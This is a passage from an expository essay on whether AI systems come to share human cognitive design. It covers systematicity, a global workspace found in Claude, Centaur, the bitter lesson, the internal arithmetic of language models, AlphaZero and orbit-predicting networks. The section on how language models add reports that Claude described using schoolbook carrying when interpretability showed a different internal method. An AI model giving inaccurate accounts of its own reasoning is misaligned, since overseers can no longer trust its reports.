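Language models may help with this. *CogRec* (2025) describes a Soar agent that queries a language model when it reaches an impasse and stores the solution as a permanent rule. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), language models write rules for Soar. These hybrids keep Soar's humanlike design but get much of their knowledge from a network that nobody designed to work like a person.

### Three ways to end up with a human design

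The most direct way for AI to copy human cognitive architecture is for designers to imitate it deliberately, as Soar's did. Sumers and colleagues recommend doing more of this by organizing language agents around working memory, long-term memory and a decision cycle, which are all ideas from older cognitive architectures.

AI could also converge on the human design independently, if engineers working on the same problems arrive at the solutions that evolution produced. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved similar eyes separately. Fan and Lan compared ten older architectures with modern language agents and found many of the same mechanisms in both, often without any documented link between them. They did not count mechanisms as the same just because they shared a label, since "memory" can refer to anything from a log of events to a library of skills.

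But a missing citation is weak evidence of independence, because engineers may copy what they notice about their own remembering and planning without citing anyone. Fan and Lan also don't claim that independent reviewers would have classified the mechanisms the same way.

A third possibility is that a language model picks up human habits that nobody tried to build in, because human writing reflects the minds that produced it. The model could copy the behavior without the mechanism. For example, people sometimes lose track of an early step in a long proof because their working memory is small. A model trained on many such proofs could learn to make similar mistakes even though the whole proof fits in its prompt. The model might instead learn something like the human process, because that is a good way to predict what people write. Researchers would have to look inside the model, or test it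 on unfamiliar problems, to find out which had happened.

Whether a resemblance to human cognition is designed, inherited or convergent affects how long it is likely to last. Designers can stop imitating people once something else works better. Inherited features should weaken in systems that learn less from human writing and more from their own trial and error, while convergent features should appear in those systems too if they face problems like the ones people face. The best evidence for convergence would therefore come from machines that learned with little or no human data.

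## Why might AI end up sharing the human design?

Some people expect AI to end up sharing the human design through imitation, others through convergence or inheritance. Any of them could be right about one part of the mind and wrong about another. Those who expect imitation think other designs will fail at things people find easy.

### Does flexible thought need symbols?

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn gave what is still the best-known argument that a thinking machine would need a humanlike format of thought. They observed that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this feature of thought systematicity, and argued roughly as follows:

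1. The ability to think one thing regularly comes with the ability to think other things made from the same parts.
2. A mind that builds its thoughts out of symbols would have this feature. "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" contain the same symbols in a different order, so whatever produces one can produce the other.
3. A neural network can lack it. Someone could build a network with a unit for "John loves Mary" and nothing for "Mary loves John".
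4. So being a neural network doesn't explain why human thought is systematic. If a network is reliably systematic, that is because it implements a system of symbols.

This matters for belief because beliefs have to combine. If an agent could believe that its neighbor lent an umbrella to its friend, but couldn't consider that the friend lent it to the neighbor, the agent would have trouble correcting its mistakes.

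In 2023 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a transformer to be systematic without building any symbols into it. They trained it on a long series of small, randomly generated tasks, each with its own rules, which the network had to infer from a few examples (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). For instance, the examples might show that "dax" means a red dot, "lug" means a blue dot and "dax fep" means three red dots. "Lug fep" then means three blue dots, although none of the examples contains that combination. On new tasks the network was as accurate as people and made some of the same mistakes.

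Critics soon found that the network failed on trivial variations of what it had learned. Its answers depended on arbitrary details, such as which nonsense word was paired with which meaning. It also couldn't handle more repetitions than it had seen in training, whereas a person who understands a word for "three times" has no trouble with one for "seven times". Millière and Buckner think the dispute depends partly on whether the goal is to match an ideal symbol system, which would never make such mistakes, or real people, who are sometimes unsystematic. But people rarely make mistakes because a nonsense word means blue instead of red, so these failures suggest that the network matches neither.

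Tests of other transformers have given similarly uneven results. The networks almost always succeeded when a familiar word appeared in a new position in a familiar kind of sentence, but almost always failed when the sentence structure itself was new, such as a longer chain of phrases like "the umbrella on the chair in the hall by the door". Wu and colleagues argued in 2024 that many of these failures came from accidental features of the tests' answer format. Transformers did much better once the researchers removed those features.

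Researchers have also looked for symbol-like processes inside networks. In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found that language models keep track of who has what by marking the members of each pair with a shared vector. Given "Ana has the green umbrella and Ben has the red one", a model adds one vector to its representations of "Ana" and "green" and another to those of "Ben" and "red". Symbol systems use variables for much the same purpose. In another study, a transformer learned to use its activations as addressable memory for storing and retrieving the values of variables.

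Philosophers disagree about whether this amounts to a language of thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that psychologists would learn nothing from a network that merely implemented symbols. McGrath and Russin reply that psychologists could learn from it what kind of structure the symbols have, and whether a learner needs that structure from the start or can acquire it from data. Whoever is right about psychology, if networks become systematic by developing something like symbols during training, they will share a feature of human thought that nobody copied. The argument from systematicity would then support convergence more than deliberate imitation.

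### Built-in knowledge

Other researchers want to copy what young children know as well as the format of their thoughts. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Lake, Tomer Ullman and colleagues argued that machines should start with a rough grasp of physics and psychology, as infants seem to. Infants expect objects to keep existing when out of sight and people to pursue their goals. Lake and colleagues also wanted machines to learn by building models of what causes what, not just by finding patterns.

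One of their examples was the video game *Frostbite*. DeepMind's game-playing network trained on it for about 924 hours, while the human player it competed with had practiced for about two. A person who has learned the game can switch at once to a new goal, such as finishing with the lowest possible score, but the network would have had to train again. What it had learned didn't combine with new desires the way beliefs do.

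Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a design in 2022 with separate modules for several of these jobs. If it controlled a robot on a cloudy day, a perception module would register the clouds, and a world model would predict what would happen with and without an umbrella. The world model would predict whether the robot will get wet, for example, but ignore details such as where each raindrop will land. A cost module would rate how bad each predicted outcome would be, and an actor would choose between them. The design also has a short-term memory and a module that adjusts the others to suit the task. It separates belief-like states from desire-like ones about as clearly as Lewis's Ramsey sentences do.

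Part of this design exists, though it is far from complete. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could then plan simple movements for robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories, such as picking up a cup. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop world models. He still thinks language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026).

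Seol (2026), in *The Giant Hippocampus*, proposes copying the brain more closely, with differently built modules for vision, hearing, memory and control, because regions of the cortex differ in structure. The main evidence from AI is that convolutional networks, whose design assumes that nearby pixels belong together, learned to recognize images from much less data than later designs needed. But given enough data, later designs such as the vision transformer do very well without that assumption. A vision transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens.

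If people handle unfamiliar problems well because of built-in knowledge and causal models, AI that lacks them should handle such problems badly. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests something close to this prediction. The puzzles come without instructions, so players must work out what the controls do and how to win. People can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was about 0.5%, which seemed to confirm the prediction. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%. In September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles.

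These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that handling novelty requires a human design. Developers don't publish every detail of their models, but they present these as general-purpose systems, not as systems with special modules for physics and psychology. Someone who favors a human design could point out that Astra scored 99.9% the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Human working memory helps keep the right information in view during a long task, so Astra seems to have benefited from outside help with something minds have to do. But the software may do it in a way that no person does.

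The benchmark score also doesn't account for how much experience a system needed beforehand. Lake and colleagues objected both to how networks performed and to how much practice they needed, and a high score after an enormous amount of training doesn't answer the second objection.

### Do networks come to represent the world alike?

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that capable networks are converging on the same way of representing the world, even when they train on different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. They reasoned that images and text both come from the same world, that a network that has to do many different tasks has few good ways to represent it, and that larger networks are more likely to find one of them.

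To test this, Huh and colleagues gave photographs to vision models and the photographs' captions to language models. For each photograph, they found the other photographs that the vision model represented most similarly, and they did the same for its caption in the language model. The score was the fraction of these nearest neighbors that matched, so two matches out of ten would give 0.2. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1. They left open whether the remaining difference was noise or real disagreement.

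Later tests have given the idea partial support. Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) trained a program to translate one text model's representations into another's without any examples of the same passage represented by both. This would be very hard if the two models had little in common. But Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that larger networks get higher scores on some measures of similarity simply because they are larger. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, although different networks still tended to represent the same items as close neighbors.

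Even complete agreement between networks would be weak evidence that they share the human design. Two networks can represent the same facts but use them differently, just as two people with the same map can plan different routes. Networks might also agree because they all learned from photographs and captions made by people, which reflect what people notice and choose to record. In that case, the networks would have inherited the similarity from people rather than converged on it independently.

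### A workspace nobody designed

Stronger evidence comes from research on how a language model uses its representations. According to global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, many specialized processes in the brain work in parallel outside awareness. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it. For example, someone walking to work keeps their balance without thinking about it. If it occurs to them that it may rain, they can tell a friend, change their route or try to remember where they left their umbrella. An occurrent belief would be in the workspace, while a standing belief would stay outside it until needed.

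Some engineers have tried to build such a workspace deliberately. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes a 2021 proposal by Rufin VanRullen and Ryota Kanai to connect separately trained vision and language networks through one, and a more recent project that added one to existing language models. Researchers at Anthropic instead looked for a workspace that had developed without anyone designing it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, mainly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the Jacobian lens, the tool with which Sutradhar and Roger looked for private doubts in their model. Gurnee and colleagues built the lens in three steps:

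1. They took the activations at one layer for one token, and calculated how a tiny change to them would affect the model's final layer at that token and at every later one.
2. They averaged these effects over many positions in a thousand texts.
3. They used the averages to give every token in the model's vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations generally dispose the model to say, either immediately or later on.

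If *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> stands for the activations at layer ℓ and token *t*, the average for that layer is

*J*<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂*h*<sub>final,t′</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub>

where *t*′ is *t* or any later token. The averaging separates a general readiness to talk about something from the peculiarities of one text. If a change raises the score of "umbrella" by 0.3 in every context, the average is 0.3. If it does so in only one context out of a hundred, the average is 0.003.

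The lens gives a direction in the space of activations for each token. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of activations that combine only a few of these directions the J-space. They chose the directions only for their connection to words, but found that the same directions also did several other jobs of a workspace:

- **Holding something in mind.** When Claude had to work out 3<sup>2</sup> − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7.
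- **Reasoning.** On a question whose answer depended on how many legs an ant has, the researchers replaced the direction for "ant" with the one for "spider". Claude answered 8 instead of 6.
- **Many uses for one idea.** Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French". Claude then named the language as French, gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello" and named the franc as the country's old currency.
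- **Selectivity.** After the same replacement, Claude went on writing in Spanish when it only had to continue the passage. With the whole J-space suppressed, it could still write fluently, but it struggled with complex reasoning.

Gurnee and colleagues also report three structural similarities to a workspace. The J-space plays this role mainly in the middle layers, it holds only a small part of what the model represents, and more of the model's circuits read from and write to its directions than to other directions. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has the theory's full architecture. The brain sustains the contents of its workspace through loops between regions, but a transformer passes information through its layers only once for each token and has no clearly separate modules to compete for entry.

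Among the outside experts whose responses Anthropic published alongside the research, two neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory were enthusiastic. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution to the problem of flexible thinking, which brains and machines both arrive at. They were less sure about "ignition", the sudden burst of activity that a strong enough stimulus triggers across the human brain after about a quarter of a second, while a slightly weaker one fades away. In further tests, Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude's early layers represent ambiguous evidence as ambiguous, but that the J-space quickly settles on one interpretation.

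The size of Claude's workspace is also uncertain. About 25 words can be active in it at once, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But many of the words overlap in meaning, and further analysis reduced them to about six distinct ideas, with one or two in each layer. Asking Claude to hold a concept in mind made its arithmetic only moderately worse.

In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues say there is strong evidence that some of Claude's representations are unusually available for reasoning and report. They think the evidence is weaker that these representations form one unified system, and weaker still that the system is a workspace serving separate modules. The lens picks out directions that affect a model's later output, so those directions should also have wide effects inside the model, even if they work through unrelated mechanisms. The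 lens can also miss a concept such as "sheepdog" if the model's vocabulary has no single token for it, which makes the workspace's capacity hard to measure.

A comment on the LessWrong post *a global workspace in language models* accepts that the lens finds meaningful directions but denies that it separates anything like conscious processing from the rest. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there are more directions than dimensions, so the directions may together cover the whole space. They therefore limit the J-space to combinations of a few directions. Similarly, three arrows 120 degrees apart can together reach any point on a sheet of paper, but using one arrow at a time reaches only the points on three lines. The J-space is therefore a small part of the whole space, though the limit on how many directions to combine is somewhat arbitrary. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the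 brick wall* objects that the J-space is unfalsifiable as a way to track consciousness, but that is a different question from how Claude is organized.

The main results seem to extend beyond Claude. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internal workings of language models at Google DeepMind, replicated them in Qwen 3.6 27B. He is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but takes no firm position on how closely it resembles a global workspace. He also suggests why such a memory would develop. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves "basketball" before it is clear whether sports will be relevant. Many other names also lead to "basketball", and many later processes can use it, so a shared format is efficient. This explanation doesn't depend on anything specific to humans, so it is a good argument for convergence.

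Results from a different design are mixed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the lens to models that run information through the same layers repeatedly, which is a little closer to the brain's loops. In Ouro-2.6B, the lens detected the language of a passage more clearly when the task depended on it, as expected of a selective workspace. In a version with extra reasoning training, the lens detected the language equally well whether or not the task depended on it. That version also settled on an interpretation more abruptly, but so did a scrambled control, so this is weak evidence of ignition.

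We also don't know whether Claude's workspace arose by convergence or inheritance. A model that predicts human writing might develop a workspace because the writers had one. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space even in a model that had only been pre-trained, so assistant training isn't the cause, but inheritance remains possible because pre-training data is largely human writing. The transformer's design could also be responsible, because attention lets each token draw information from any earlier one. *The Ignition Index* (2026) proposes testing this by comparing transformers with Mamba, which lacks that kind of attention. Finding a workspace in a system that had only played games against itself would be better evidence of convergence, because the system couldn't have inherited it from human writing.

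### Learning to choose as people do

Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to give a model human ways of thinking. They trained a version of Llama, called Centaur, on human choices from psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people whose data it hadn't trained on. It also predicted people's choices when the story around a familiar task changed, as when Binz and colleagues replaced the two rockets in a game with magic carpets but kept the same probabilities.

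They then compared Centaur's activations with brain scans of people playing the game. For each person and brain region, they used part of the data to fit a formula that predicted brain activity from the activations, and tested it on the rest. Centaur's activations predicted brain activity better than the original Llama's did. The researchers took this as a sign that learning to predict people's choices had made Llama's internal representations more like a person's.

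Da Pelo and colleagues call this kind of inference the "ascription fallacy", which means explaining a machine's behavior by the mechanism that produces the same behavior in people. Planes and birds both fly, for example, but planes don't flap their wings. Centaur's training rewarded it for matching people's choices, so we would expect a good match however it works inside. They think the brain scans are inconclusive too. A brain and a model that follow the same game will both register its rewards and choices, so one can help predict the other even if they process this information differently. Centaur's advantage over Llama also shrank in the deeper layers. In their own comparison, Da Pelo and colleagues found that a procedure could also match the scans closely without reading a model's activations.

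A better test would interfere with the mechanism that produces Centaur's choices. When people have to remember something else while they play, they rely less on their knowledge of where the rockets usually go, because planning uses working memory. Centaur might predict this change if the prompt mentioned the extra task, because it could have learned how distracted people play. To show that Centaur plans as people do, an experimenter would need to reduce some limited resource inside it and find that its planning got worse in the same way.

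Some language models did about as well as Centaur without its special training, which suggests that ordinary training on text already teaches models a lot about how people choose. Many models therefore seem to inherit human behavior, but it hasn't been proven that they also inherit the mechanisms that produce it in people.

### Learning from less language

Language models need far more words to learn language than children do. The organizers of BabyLM, a competition to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child has encountered fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or very roughly 11 trillion words, which is about 100,000 times as many.

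Noam Chomsky and his followers argue that children can learn grammar from so little language because they are born knowing what human grammars can be like. The sentences a child hears fit many possible grammars, but children settle on the right one without trying the obvious wrong ones or being explicitly corrected. Millière and Buckner point out that large language models don't refute this argument, because they learn from much more language than children do. The models do undermine an older and stronger claim, that grammar can't be learned from the statistics of language alone.

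If human learners are efficient because of how their minds are built, engineers who want models to learn from less data have a reason to copy that design. But comparing only the number of words that children and language models learn from exaggerates the difference between them. Children also see, touch and try things, and ask questions. Evolution shaped human brains over millions of years, while a language model starts with random weights.

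Experiments with small models also suggest that some of the efficiency doesn't require built-in grammar. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues trained general-purpose models only on text in which every verb came directly after its subject. The models could have learned simply to match each verb to the word before it. Instead they learned to match it to its subject, even when many words separated the two, as in "The keys to the old wooden cabinet are missing". Engineers may also find it cheaper to generate more data than to work out how children learn from so little, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can set a problem and check the answer.

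## Why might AI reach knowledge by a different route?

Many features of the human mind are solutions to problems that computers have in a different form or don't have at all. People can keep only a few things in mind at once, so it helps them to group information into familiar patterns. Most neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a grandmaster can't choose a move by checking billions of positions, as Deep Blue did. Forgetting helps a mind that would otherwise have to search through everything it had ever stored. ACT-R, a computer model of human cognition, copies this forgetting, but forgetting is much less useful in a database with a good index.

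Computers can also share what they learn more easily than people can. Suppose 1,000 robots in different towns each record what the sky looks like in the morning and whether it rains that day. If they pool their records every night, each robot gains almost three years' worth of mornings every day. People can pool their experience only by talking, writing and showing, while an engineer can copy a network's weights exactly onto many machines.

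The amount of data also differs. Felin and Holweg calculate in *Theory Is All You Need* that someone reading 150 words a minute without stopping would need about 164,000 years to read the training text of a language model from early 2024. With that much data, a machine can learn by methods that would fail for a child.

But different limits can lead to similar solutions. A standard language model compares tokens with one another, and the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so a text ten times as long takes about 100 times as many. A machine processing a long text therefore benefits from picking out what matters, as people do. Engineers may well rediscover some parts of the human design even if they abandon others.

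### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from the history of AI that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. He gave four main examples:

- **Chess.** Most researchers tried to program in human understanding of the game, but deep search beat the world champion. Some of them complained that people don't play chess that way.
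- **Go.** Researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using human knowledge of the game. About 20 years after the breakthrough in chess, search and learning from self-play succeeded there too.
- **Speech recognition.** In a competition in the 1970s, some programs used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that knew less and calculated more beat them.
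- **Vision.** Early programs looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Modern networks learn for themselves what to look for, and they perform much better.

Sutton thinks researchers keep making this mistake because built-in knowledge helps at first. Suppose the computation that a dollar buys doubles every two years. Over a three-year project, it grows less than threefold, so building in knowledge may be the best way to improve a program. After 20 years, a dollar buys about 1,000 times as much computation, and a general method that can use all of it may overtake a program that relies on built-in knowledge.

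Sutton concludes that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". This is strong evidence against copying people's ideas about their own minds, but those ideas may be wrong. A chess player who says she looks for weak pawns may be leaving out most of what her brain does. So the failure of programs based on such reports doesn't show that copying the actual human design would fail. Sutton also wants AI agents to resemble people in at least one way. He wants them to be able to make discoveries as people do, without having people's discoveries built in.

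Critics can reply that successful systems still contain a lot of human design. Sutton himself mentions that vision networks use convolution, which builds in an assumption about images. Felin and Holweg point out that the designers of machine learning systems choose the data, the network's structure, the measure of success and the kind of human feedback. Each choice reflects some idea about what matters, although people often describe machine learning as free of theory.

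This reply shows that AI needs designers, but not that the designers need to copy the human mind. People invented the procedure that adjusts a language model's weights, but few would call it a model of human thought. The vision transformer also showed that convolution is less essential than it once seemed, as Sutton would predict.

### Learning from experience

Language models only partly fit the bitter lesson. They improve with more computation, but most of their knowledge comes from human writing. Sutton regards this as a serious limitation. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he illustrated it with a video of a baby crawling around and examining its toys. He said that people can generate new knowledge from experience in this way and that language models still couldn't.

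In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that imitating people is unlikely to take AI far beyond them in fields such as mathematics and science, because theorems nobody has proved aren't in the training data. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. These agents would keep learning for years instead of starting again with each conversation, and would act through software, instruments and robots as well as chat.

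Their rewards would also come from what happens in the world rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. Suppose a forecaster rates a robot's decisions about when to take an umbrella, and she wrongly believes that low-flying swallows always mean rain. Her ratings will teach the robot to take an umbrella whenever swallows fly low. If its reward instead depends on how wet it gets, it can find out that she is wrong.

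Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

Mathematics suits this method unusually well because the checker is quick and reliable. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier systems of this kind mastered games and simulations but didn't extend to open-ended problems. They suggest letting a user's goal determine which measurements count as a reward. If the user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, and the system could adjust that combination according to how satisfied the user later is. It isn't clear how well this would work when success takes years or nobody can measure it. Experience can also be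 slow to collect, since a robot has to wait to see the results of its actions.

An agent like this would learn in a more human way than a language model does, because babies also learn by acting and seeing what happens. But nothing in its training would push it toward human ways of storing or using what it had learned, so if Silver and Sutton are right, AI's thinking could become less human despite this change in how it learns.

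### Reasoning without words

Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the best medium for a machine's reasoning. Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers have often trained them to make it resemble a person's. A system that learned how to think from experience might find a more efficient medium.

Shibo Hao and colleagues tested an alternative to reasoning in words in 2024, using a version of the small language model GPT-2. At each step of its reasoning, the model fed its final activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. On a set of logic puzzles that required planning, it answered 97% correctly, compared with about 78% when it reasoned in words. On school mathematics problems it did worse, answering 34% correctly compared with 43%.

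A word commits the model to one next step, whereas activations can represent several possible steps at once. That probably helped with the puzzles, where an early mistake leads to a dead end. But the experiment used a very small model, and reasoning in words worked better for the mathematics.

Humans can also reason without words. The language of thought that Fodor proposed is not English or any other spoken language, and some people with severe damage to the brain's language areas can still do arithmetic and play chess. A machine that reasoned in activations might therefore be fairly close to what human brains do, even if its reasoning differed from what people write down.

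### How language models add

Arithmetic is a good place to compare mechanisms, because most people learn the same procedure at school. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36 + 59 without writing any steps. They found two processes running in parallel:

1. One process estimated the size of the answer. It registered that the model was adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and concluded that the sum was somewhere near 92.
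2. The other process worked out the last digit. It registered that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and looked up the fact that such sums end in 5.
3. The model combined the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, 95 is the closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They found no sign that it had used this method. Claude presumably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add through whatever changes to its weights reduced its errors. In Da Pelo and colleagues' terms, its addition matches the schoolbook method functionally but not structurally.

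Claude also used its process for adding last digits when no one had asked for a sum. In a list of scientific references, it had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. The part of the network that responds to adding a 6 and a 9 became active. When the researchers replaced it with the part for adding two 9s, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

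Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three other models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama got 98% of them right and the other two got about 80%. All three represented a number partly by its position along a line and partly by its position on several circles, a combination that Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalized helix. On a circle with a period of *T*, the number *a* has the coordinates

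(cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*))

The models used circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with a period of 10, numbers with the same last digit are in the same place, as if on a clock with ten hours. To add 36 and 59 on this circle, the model adds six tenths of a turn to nine tenths. That makes one and a half turns, which ends at the position for 5. On the circle with a period of 100, 36 hundredths of a turn and 59 hundredths make 95 hundredths. The circles with periods of 2 and 5 work the same way, and the model combines the results from all four to get the answer.

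To test whether the models used this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for the first number in a sum with the values that their helix formula gave for another number. They then measured how much this moved the model toward the new answer. In GPT-J, the helix values had about 86% of the effect of copying over the other number's real activations. Values from a formula with the same number of terms but no circles had only 37%.

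The helix explains multiplication by 1.5 and division less well, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too. Another group had concluded that models add using many separate rules of thumb rather than a single method. The findings about Claude seem to fit between these accounts, with a rule for each pair of last digits and a separate estimate of size.

Nobody teaches children to add by rotating numbers around circles, so a model that adds this way is good evidence that a machine can reach the same answers by another route. But even this route shows some human influence. People write numbers in base 10, probably because they have ten fingers, and that makes a circle with a period of 10 useful. Claude also has a memorized table of single-digit sums, as many people do, and a rough sense of how big an answer should be, as people do.

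### What AlphaZero learned from itself

Claude learned from human writing, so its similarities to people could all be inherited. DeepMind's AlphaZero is a better test because it was given only the rules of chess and learned everything else by playing against itself. Its network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to explore the most promising continuations before choosing a move. After the game, training adjusts the network so that its estimates are closer to the actual result and its probabilities better match the moves the search favored. The improved network then plays more games.

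AlphaZero began by playing almost at random. After 44 million games it was stronger than Stockfish, the leading chess program of the time. In a 1,000-game match between them, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero still searched far more than any person could, but it relied more on its evaluation of each position and less on search than earlier programs had.

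In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's activations. They found many, such as whether the opponent was threatening checkmate in one move and which side had the stronger pieces. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it can't have inherited these concepts from one. This supports convergence. A skeptic could object that the probes could find only concepts the researchers had thought of, and that chess is a narrow domain in which any good player has to notice a threat of checkmate.

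Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people didn't already have. They compared the lines of play that AlphaZero chose with weaker ones that it had considered, and searched for directions in its activations that separated the two. They kept a direction only if it seemed to be missing from human games and if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. Then they tested the concepts on four top grandmasters, who:

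1. tried to find the best moves in a set of positions;
2. studied the moves that AlphaZero would have played in them;
3. tried to solve new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

All four players did better on the new positions than they had at the start. The concepts had no names, and nobody had defined them for the players in words. With so few players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to the test.

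These results can support either side. AlphaZero learned without human data and found ideas that centuries of human play had missed. But grandmasters could apparently learn those ideas from a few examples, so they weren't beyond a human mind. Schut and colleagues had discarded every idea that the weaker network couldn't learn. AlphaZero may know things about chess that no person could learn, and this experiment would not have found them.

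### Predicting orbits without Newton

A different route may also lead to accurate predictions without the understanding people would expect to accompany them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tested this with planets. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to falling apples and tides. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that could predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

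They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, explaining more than 99.99% of the variation in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law depends on the masses of the planet and the sun and the distance between them. A network that already represented solar systems in Newton's terms should have learned this easily, but this one's answers for our own solar system were poor.

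Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to give the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The search found a different formula for each of five samples. In one formula, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. When a comparison model received the masses, positions and velocities directly, the search found Newton's law every time. The network seemed to rely on shortcuts that worked for predicting orbits and not for much else.

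They found something similar in networks trained on Othello. When they trained one to draw the board, it often put discs in the wrong places, but the incorrect board allowed the same legal moves as the real one. This suggests that a network's record of the board may contain only as much detail as its predictions require, which is consistent with the earlier finding that Othello-GPT used such a record to predict moves.

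*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the result depends heavily on the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn which positions were next to each other. Liu and colleagues used continuous numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes. These changes improved the predictions, but the network still didn't represent forces accurately.

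Their third change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions. In Newton's physics, that is enough. If a planet moves from 4 to 5 along some line in one step, it would reach 6 in the next step if nothing pulled on it. If it reaches only 5.8, the missing 0.2 shows the effect of gravity. More generally, for a short time step Δ*t* and an acceleration *a*,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + *a*Δ*t*<sup>2</sup>

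With two positions as input, the network developed an almost perfect internal record of the gravitational force, which a simple probe could read. With 100 positions, its record of the force was less accurate, but it represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, which is closer to Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses than to Newton's explanation of them by gravity.

The network that saw more positions also made better predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to small errors. Training that rewards only accurate prediction may therefore favor Kepler's approach even when Newton's is available. Liu and colleagues believe that the three changes require little knowledge of the law, but they chose to show the network two positions because they already knew that Newton's equations need only two. In this case, the network learned Newton's approach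 because of human knowledge built into the design, which doesn't fit a simple reading of the bitter lesson.

The orbit study is weaker evidence of a gap between machines and people than it may seem. Nearly 80 years passed between Kepler's first laws and Newton's *Principia*, and most people can catch a ball without being able to state any law of motion. The networks were also small and trained only on data about planets. But people who learn Newton's law can apply it to problems that look nothing like an orbit. A belief about gravity should be available for many kinds of reasoning, and what the first network learned was not available in that way.

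### Theories that run ahead of the data

Felin and Holweg think this kind of failure reflects a general difference between AI and people. In their view, AI extrapolates from past data, while people form theories that go beyond the data and then look for supporting evidence. They use the term "data-belief asymmetry" for the gap between what someone believes and what the existing evidence supports, and argue that new knowledge depends on this gap.

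The main example is powered flight. In 1888 the scientist Joseph LeConte argued that people would never build a flying machine, because no bird heavier than 50 pounds could fly. Lord Kelvin, a leading physicist of the time, agreed. Otto Lilienthal died in a gliding accident in 1896. In 1903, nine weeks before the Wright brothers succeeded, another attempt failed in front of a large audience, and the *New York Times* estimated that success would take between one million and ten million years.

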